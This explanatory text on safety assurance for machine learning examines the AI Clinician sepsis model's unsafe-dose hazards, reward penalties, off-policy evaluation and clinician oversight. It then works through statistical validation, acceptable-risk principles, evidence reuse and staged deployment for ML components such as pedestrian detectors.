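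At each data point, Festor and colleagues compared the dose the doctors gave with the dose the AI Clinician recommended. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions for hazards A, B and D (p < 0.05), and this held over a range of blood-pressure thresholds. The difference for hazard C was not significant, but hazard C had only 661 data points, so the two rates would have to differ by more than 5 percentage points to reach significance, compared with about 0.8 points for hazard A. The test treats all data points as independent, although a patient whose pressure stays low for hours contributes several, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest.

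Across all four hazards, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of the data points, and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The doctors' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. The table may count some decisions under two hazards, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Some of the doctors' decisions may also have been reasonable. They left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill by other measures, perhaps judging that these patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained in the data.

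### Adding a penalty to the reward

To discourage the unsafe decisions, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met the definition of a hazard. In the worked example, r becomes −30 and the estimate falls from 40 to 38.9 instead of rising to 41.9. They found by trial and error how large the penalty had to be to change the policy, and then retrained the model with Q-learning.

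| Policy | Unsafe decisions | Share of data points | Estimated value, median (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 (−1.5 to 0.6) |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 (99.5 to 99.5) |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 (89.2 to 90) |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to correct untreated low blood pressure. But it still made nearly 19,000 unsafe decisions. These counts come from the training data, so they do not show how the policy would behave with patients from another hospital.

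The effect is likely small partly because the model groups patients. If the retrained model still uses 750 states, it recommends the same doses for everyone in a state. If only one in ten data points in a state has a blood pressure below 55, the penalty for withholding treatment in that state averages 3 points instead of 30, and the model may still recommend it. A separate rule that checked each patient's blood pressure could block the unsafe dose every time.

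Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without significantly compromising performance. The estimated values only weakly support this. The retrained policy's value includes the penalties, so the drop from 99.5 to 90 could come from the stricter scoring alone or partly from lower survival. To tell which, the researchers would have to score both policies with the original reward.

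The values also make little sense as survival rates. If survival still counted as +100 and death as −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and the doctors' value of 0 would mean that half the patients died. In the original data, about a fifth died.

### A penalty compared with a ban

The same rewards of +100 and −100 show how much a penalty of 30 points weighs. A patient with a survival probability p has an expected reward of

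100 · p − 100 · (1 − p) = 200 · p − 100

so 30 points are worth 15 percentage points of survival. The table applies this to two invented patients with high blood pressure, for whom the highest vasopressor dose would be hazard B. The second has had a bleed around the brain, and the brain's arteries have gone into spasm. Festor and colleagues mention that doctors may deliberately keep the blood pressure of such patients abnormally high.

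| Patient | Survival with highest dose | Survival with lower dose | Value of highest dose, before and after penalty | Value of lower dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 82% | 80% | 64, then 34 | 60 |
| With arterial spasm | 85% | 60% | 70, then 40 | 20 |

Without a penalty, the model recommends the highest dose for both patients. With the penalty, it recommends the lower dose for the typical patient but still recommends the highest dose for the patient with arterial spasm, because the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Banning the highest dose would give both patients the lower dose and reduce the second patient's chance of survival from 85% to 60%.

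However, the penalty applies at every step. If the second patient needed the highest dose for two steps, the penalties would add up to 60 points and reduce the value of that dose to 10, below the lower dose's 20. Over a long treatment, even a moderate penalty can therefore have the same effect as a ban. The model must also be able to identify the rare patient from the recorded data, or it will treat both patients alike.

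A ban on withholding treatment has an advantage over a penalty when the model's estimate of the benefit is wrong. Imagine 200 patients with low blood pressure whose records look the same. At the bedside, doctors can see that 100 of them are coping well, so they withhold vasopressors, and 90 survive. They treat the other 100, who look worse, and 70 survive, though only 60 would have survived without the drug. In the records, survival is 90% without treatment and 70% with it, which gives values of 80 and 40. A penalty of 30 for withholding treatment reduces the 80 to 50, so the model still recommends no treatment for anyone, which a ban would prevent.

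Developers therefore have to decide how far they trust the estimated benefits. They could also ban an action except for patients with a recorded diagnosis that justifies it. Either way, they need to know the hazards in advance. Festor and colleagues name several that they did not include, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician could also recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice, because it does not take a patient's earlier states into account.

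### Judging a policy that no doctor has followed

The main objection to the AI Clinician is that nobody has shown that its advice helps patients or spares them harm. The hazard counts show which doses it would recommend, but not what would have happened to patients who received them. The developers estimate those outcomes with off-policy evaluation, which uses records produced under one policy to estimate the results of another.

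Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to act as the AI Clinician would have. The weight of a record is the product, over all its steps, of

probability of the action under the AI policy ÷ probability of the action under the doctors' policy

For this calculation, the developers assume that the AI policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, each disagreement makes a record's weight about a hundred times smaller than an agreement would. If the steps were independent, doctors would agree with the policy throughout a 14-step record only about once in 16,000 cases, and the developers' validation set had 3,417 patients. The estimate can therefore depend on a small and unusual group of patients.

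Jeter and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. They found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this score reflects only the healthiest patients, because the method discards anyone who received a drug. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They added that the doctors' policy is closer than the AI policy to giving no drugs, yet has the lowest score of the three.

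The reply shows that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold treatment. Its score could still have the same kind of bias, because patients whose doctors happened to follow its recommendations may have been easier to treat. Comparing it with the doctors' score doesn't rule this out. The method gives every record the same weight when it evaluates the doctors' own policy, so patient selection can't distort that score.

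Komorowski and colleagues also reply that they presented a proof of concept, which is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needs prospective testing. This answers the charge that they overstated their results, but leaves the benefit to patients unproven.

They also concede that four-hour steps are coarse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* by Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) suggests how much this can matter. They trained models to control insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes, then let the models treat those patients. All the models trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data. Yet evaluation on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's. Frost and colleagues used a different evaluation method and studied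 a different disease, so the size of this error cannot be applied to sepsis. Of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, three tested their models in a prospective trial with people and 45 relied on past records alone.

A model that scores well on average can also give poor advice in difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Where the viable treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower (−4.21 to 1.83). This interval includes zero, so the model may not have been worse than the doctors in these cases, but its score relative to theirs was significantly lower than in the other cases.

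*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%, but a randomised trial gives further reason for caution. On average, the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of sepsis tools, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) describe the trial, in which patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors died about as often as those who received more fluid. Tailoring doses to each patient could still help even if a general change does not, but a claim that it would cut mortality by more than half needs strong evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found no prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" and advise treating most such algorithms' output as hypotheses.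 They also doubt the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices, which the example of the 200 patients violates.

### Whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations

The AI Clinician only advises, so a doctor can reject an unsafe dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward that had a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made two of the six recommendations unsafe. They then asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

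The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The first figure rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted as stops, though the senior doctor might not have stopped the dose. For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse then argued for accepting the advice, and two junior physicians who had decided to stop it changed their minds. The screen showed explanations of the advice, but eye-tracking found that physicians looked at them no more often when the advice was unsafe.

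In Burton's terms, 83% is the diagnostic coverage of an operation-time measure. It may be lower in a real ward, because in the simulation the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and a third of the advice was unsafe, which may have kept them alert. If 1.9% of recommendations were unsafe, as for the retrained AI Clinician, physicians intervening at the simulation's rates would stop about 16 of the 19 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, and about 284 safe ones. About 95% of the recommendations they stopped would therefore be safe.

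Doctors are also less likely to catch a mistake they would make themselves. In the hospital records, they left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, so a recommendation to do the same may not strike them as unsafe. The simulation can't show whether they would notice, because its designers chose unsafe doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate. Reducing hazard A through the reward or a fixed rule is therefore more important than it would seem from the 83%.

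According to Habli and colleagues, the system adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, but if they don't, they accept its advice blindly. Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment suggests that doctors can sometimes do something in between. They gave 228 critical-care physicians in the United States difficult written cases, with or without advice from their model. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, although following the advice every time would have achieved only 31.8%. Many of them changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The advice also made physicians more likely to choose the exact treatment it recommended, which they did in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0%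 without advice. This effect was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

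## How repeated validation decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The penalty in the AI Clinician's reward cut its unsafe recommendations by 6%. This result shows that the change helped, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough to stop making changes. To decide that, developers need a risk limit they set before the test and a measurement they can still trust after several rounds of changes.

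### The cycle as a procedure

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, divide the work into an inner loop, which developers repeat before deployment, and an outer loop, which begins when they learn something new from operation. Suppose the ML component of an emergency brake may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. An encounter lasts from the moment a pedestrian comes into range until the car has passed or stopped, and it counts as one trial. The inner loop then has six steps:

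1. The team runs the component on test encounters and counts those in which it misses the pedestrian.
2. It compares the count with the validation target, which must be stricter than the limit because a test is only a sample.
3. If the component falls short, the team groups the misses and looks for the insufficiency behind them, such as poor detection of people under umbrellas.
4. It chooses a design-time measure that acts on the cause.
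5. It retests the changed component on new data, in every condition and not only the one it meant to improve.
6. It accepts the component, starts another round, or reduces what the component has to do.

Another round makes sense as long as the analysis finds causes the team can act on. When the gains level off, as they did for ReCogDrive after its third round of training, the team should try a different kind of measure or change the task.

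If the evidence does not converge, Burton and Herd suggest renegotiating the requirements. The team reports the known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who may add a second way of detecting people and then lower the requirements on the component. They can also restrict where the brake operates. They cannot relax the limit without compensating for it, because pedestrians would then bear the extra risk.

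Once the component meets its targets, the team also examines the safety argument. If the team finds a gap, such as an unsupported assumption about how many encounters happen at night, the component goes through the loop again.

### How much risk is acceptable

The limit of one in 10,000 has to be based on how much risk people should tolerate. British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so developers must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. Suppose adding a second sensor to a whole series of cars would cost £4 million and prevent five deaths over the cars' lifetime, or £800,000 per death prevented. British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the maker should fit the sensor. A measure that cost £150 million and prevented one death would probably not be reasonably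 practicable.

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on the risk. A recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way to other drivers. What ALARP requires also changes with technology, so measures that satisfy it today may fall short in a few years.

Other principles set a fixed limit. *Globalement au moins aussi bon*, a principle from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. This is hard to apply to many ML components because no earlier technical system did the same job. Minimum endogenous mortality requires that a system add very little to the risk of death that people already face. The failure rates it requires can be so low that an ML component is unlikely to achieve them.

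For automated cars, a positive risk balance means causing fewer crashes on average than the human drivers they replace. But an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but 10 more pedestrians would die each year.

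It also matters which human drivers the system is compared with, since an average includes people who are drunk or drowsy. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard, comparing automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers.

Developers can combine a fixed limit with ALARP, but the two need different evidence. The final test shows whether the component meets the limit. Judging ALARP requires a development record of which measures the team tried, how much each one helped, and when further work brought too little improvement to justify the effort. A component that passes the test may therefore still need improvement if a measure that takes little effort would remove many of its remaining misses.

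Engineers can estimate a failure rate, but they cannot calculate how much risk other people should bear. Where rules exist, legislators and approval authorities set the limit on acceptable risk. Elsewhere the manufacturer proposes a limit, and an assessor or authority may challenge it. Burton and Herd note that groups define acceptable risk differently, which leaves ethical questions open in the specification. Pedestrians have a large stake in the limit but seldom take part in setting it.

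### What a test without failures proves

If a component has a true failure rate p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A component with failure rate p has about a 5% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. So if a component passes n trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 trials, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the test allows some failures, it has to be longer.

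| Misses permitted in the test | Encounters needed | Chance that a component with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

In all four tests, a component exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows that a component twice as good as necessary fails the shortest test almost four times out of five. The team may then spend months looking for a weakness that does not matter.

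The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,400 after seeing one miss, a component exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a test without failures would happen at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean the component has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the component was to be safe before the test.

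Risk limits are much lower for whole vehicles than for single components. Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile as a plausible goal for automated cars. To support it, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal event. Waymo, which develops driverless cars, had driven just over 20 million miles when they wrote. It has driven far more since, but is still far short of 30 billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

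These calculations assume that trials are independent, but successive video frames are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the dependence through failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the software fails. Once a car's camera images enter such a region, they tend to stay there. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames last less than 17 minutes. If they show 100 pedestrians for ten seconds each, a cautious team would count them as 100 trials. With no misses, 100 trials support a limit of 3%, which is 300 times the required limit.

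Salako and Zhao model this with two unknowns: the overall chance X that a trial fails, and the chance Λ that a trial fails if the one before it did. In their model, the chance of a failure directly after a success is

X · (1 − Λ) ÷ (1 − X)

A detector might miss the pedestrian in 1% of frames, with the misses coming in runs of 100 frames on average, so that X = 0.01 and Λ = 0.99. After a correct frame, the chance of a miss is only about one in 10,000. The detector therefore has a 36% chance of getting through 10,000 successive frames without a miss. If the frames were independent, the chance would be practically zero.

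Salako and Zhao find that, in some situations, a test without failures gives less confidence than one with a few. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence against long runs of failures, so each trial counts for more. A test without failures cannot distinguish a reliable component from one that fails rarely but in long runs.

### What repetition does to the evidence

A 5% chance of wrongly passing a component applies to one test. Suppose a team produces 20 candidates whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, and each takes its own independent test. The chance that at least one passes is

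1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the team reports only the candidate that passed, readers see a 95% confidence claim that such a team would get by chance about two-thirds of the time.

If every test uses new data, repeated testing mainly raises the risk of accepting components that are slightly too weak, and is unlikely to let a very bad one through. A candidate with twice the permitted failure rate has only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing a test of 30,000 encounters, and the chance that at least one of 20 such candidates passes is about 5%.

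Reusing the same test data causes a different problem, because the team fits the design to the test. Suppose the first version misses 30 people in 30,000 encounters. The team studies those 30 recordings, trains on similar scenes and repeats the test with no misses. Perhaps half of the misses in traffic have causes that the recordings reveal, such as umbrellas, while the rest come from circumstances that hardly ever recur. The new version then still misses about five people in 10,000 encounters, but the repeated test seems to show that it misses fewer than one.

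Developers usually reserve independent verification data for a model they consider fit for release, as Paterson and colleagues describe. If the model fails and developers analyse why, those data have influenced the design, so the next version needs new data.

New data prevent the team from fitting the design to the test, but the overall chance of a false pass still grows with each round, since the 64% already assumes a separate test for each candidate. The team can limit this chance by making each test stricter than the last. It might allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass in the first round, 1.25% in the second, 0.625% in the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, the first three rounds then need about 36,900, 43,800 and 50,800 encounters without a miss.

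A team can use one test set for several candidates if it plans for them. With 20 candidates, a false-pass chance of 0.25% for each keeps the total at 5%, and the set needs about 59,900 encounters, twice as many as for one candidate. The team can build the candidates one after another, provided that an outside tester reports only "failed" until one passes. The team then learns nothing about particular encounters that would help it fit the next design to them.

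Reusable-holdout methods give developers somewhat more information about the test data. The developers send each question about a model to a program that holds the test data, and the program calculates the answer on both the training data and the test data. If the two answers agree closely, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. If they differ, it returns the test result with some random noise added, and it gives only a limited number of these noisy answers.

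Noise of one percentage point does little harm for a classifier with 90% accuracy, but it is a hundred times the allowed failure rate for a component that may fail once in 10,000 trials. The methods also hide the individual failures that the team needs to find causes. They can help the team choose among candidates during development, but a separate final test is more convincing for rare failures.

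### Evidence after a design change

A strict assessor would treat every retrained network as a new component and ignore its predecessor's tests. This is safe but requires a lot of testing, because each round of validation cannot reuse earlier results.

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to take earlier knowledge into account. A Bayesian analysis normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before the test, but assessors can rarely justify so much detail. With this method, they state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

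For a test of n trials without failures, the worst case puts all the good components at ε and all the bad ones just above the limit p. The confidence that the component meets the limit is then

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is one miss in 10,000 encounters and ε is one in 100,000. An assessor who is already 80% confident that the miss rate is at most ε needs about 17,300 encounters without a miss to become 95% confident that it is within the limit. With 90% initial confidence the number falls to 8,300, and with 50% it rises to 32,700. The saving depends entirely on how well the assessor can justify that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it partly from simple, non-ML safety subsystems that engineers can verify by established methods.

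To reuse evidence after a change, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* for a new system that people believe to be better than its predecessor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply it in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* to an unchanged automated vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they take this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse.

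They set the limit at one failure in 1,000 scenarios and assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In their calculation, the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace only about 120 new summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

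Even these modest figures look too high. The table shows a prior distribution that satisfies all their conditions.

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | always fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | never fails | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |

With the same 1,200 scenarios, this distribution gives a confidence of 0.847, so a worst-case method should not give 0.899. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem, so it is unclear where the difference comes from.

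They also leave changes to the software itself for future work. The belief that nothing has become worse is much harder to defend for a retrained network. Training can improve performance in one condition and worsen it in another, as when ReCogDrive learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. Burton and Herd require a demonstration that an update which improves some properties does not unacceptably degrade others. The team can check for this by replaying old recordings through the new version, but if those recordings guided the change, a good result on them proves little. Old evidence is most useful after a small change whose effects the team can trace.

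### From the test result to the claim of safety

Even a large, independent test leaves a gap between the recorded encounters and future traffic. According to *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, developers must bridge this gap by showing that the sample is representative and can expose the relevant faults, that the measured quantity correlates with actual performance, and that the result extends to failures whose causes nobody has identified.

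An experiment in the same paper shows that a test score can miss important information about how a network detects pedestrians. The researchers trained a network to detect pedestrians and covered the lower half of each detected person in a set of 383 street images. Ten of the network's internal outputs responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible, but in at most 25% when it was covered. The network had learned to detect particular body parts, which a count of missed pedestrians would not reveal. If the test set contains few people behind prams or parked cars, the score may be a poor measure of how well the network detects them.

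Burton and Herd sort such doubts into four levels, using a scheme by the economist Sheila Dow. In the example of 30,000 encounters without a miss, the first level is chance itself, such as which pedestrians happen to cross. The second is statistical uncertainty, which the 3/n rule describes, and it is the only level that a larger sample of the same kind reduces. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, such as whether the encounters resemble those in the target city. The fourth concerns whether the developers understand the structure of the problem at all, including what can count as a pedestrian.

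They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if developers have a good understanding of either the system or the task and its environment. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. The tyre-noise classifier was a favourable case because its task was narrow and engineers could inspect its prototypes.

Researchers disagree about whether to express the remaining doubt as a number. One argument for doing so is that a small doubt can outweigh a very low measured failure rate, and reporting only the rate hides this. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a component fails less than once in 100,000 trials but doesn't know how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the chance of failure in the next trial could be as high as about 1%, a thousand times the claimed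 rate.

Subjective logic, one of the proposed formalisms, separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations for the claim and s against it, a common rule is

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Eight favourable checks out of ten give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 800 out of 1,000, the uncertainty falls to 0.002, although the share of favourable checks is the same. Further rules combine the opinions on separate claims into one opinion on the whole argument, so doubt about a claim such as "the test images are representative" can lower the overall confidence even if every image passed.

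Nobody can count how often a list of triggering conditions has turned out to be complete, so the numbers have to come from an expert's estimate of the uncertainty. Burton and Herd object that the final confidence value rests on inputs that are themselves uncertain and subjective. Their objection applies to quantitative methods in general, including Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory, a related way of calculating with degrees of belief.

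Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, mostly rely on structured judgement instead. Their method is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded miss in the rain. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that all the rain images came from one afternoon. The team answers each defeater with new evidence or changes the claim, until reviewers no longer consider the remaining doubts significant. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating an overall confidence value as a research topic.

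This makes the reasons for a decision open to criticism, but two reviewers may still disagree about when a doubt becomes insignificant. They may also overlook the same problems as the developers. Bloomfield and colleagues mention personal bias as one source of doubt and suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

Confidence estimates are most convincing when they are based on things the team can count. When they depend on experts' guesses, they are more useful for finding weak points than for setting a release threshold. For example, if doubling the test set hardly changes the overall confidence, but a little doubt about representativeness lowers it sharply, the team knows to examine its sampling next. A rule to release every component with a calculated confidence above 0.95 would rely too heavily on the experts' guesses.

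### When operation has to supply the rest

Design-time evidence is not enough when the risk limit is too low to verify by testing, when important triggering conditions remain unknown, or when the environment will change after release. The system then needs operation-time measures, field monitoring or both. If these are still not enough, its makers should restrict the system further or not deploy it.

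An operation-time measure can lower the reliability required of the model. Suppose the vehicle may miss only one pedestrian in a million, and tests support a miss rate of one in 10,000 for the network. A checker that catches 99% of the network's misses would reduce the combined rate to one in a million. To show 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 independent misses, and the checker must catch all of them. This seems like much less work than testing the whole system on three million encounters.

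But a network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 takes three million encounters to produce 300 misses. The team saves effort only if it can produce misses another way, such as with difficult simulated scenes, and can show that these misses resemble those on the road. Burton and Herd find this resemblance especially hard to show for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs are rare and nobody can define them precisely.

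Field monitoring can build up evidence in stages, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes for aircraft. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, while the tests before certification might include only 1,000. The certification authority therefore needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. If those months pass without a failure, they count as evidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

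*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since formalised this "confidence bootstrapping" for automated vehicles, with conservative bounds on failure-free operation over a limited future period. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. A small first stage limits the harm if the claim is wrong. If the true rate is one miss in 10,000 encounters, a first stage of 1,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of containing a miss, while a million encounters would contain about 100 misses.

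Staged deployment still exposes people to a risk that testing has not ruled out, so it can justify only the last part of the argument. It also depends on noticing failures. A car that never detected a pedestrian may record nothing unusual if the person jumps out of the way, so the maker needs another sensor, recorded video or reports from people to discover the failure. If operation reveals a new triggering condition or contradicts an assumption, the maker must follow the outer loop in Burton and Herd's scheme and restrict the system or take it out of service until a new argument accounts for the finding. A good operating record may justify wider operating conditions, but only after the team repeats the assurance cycle.
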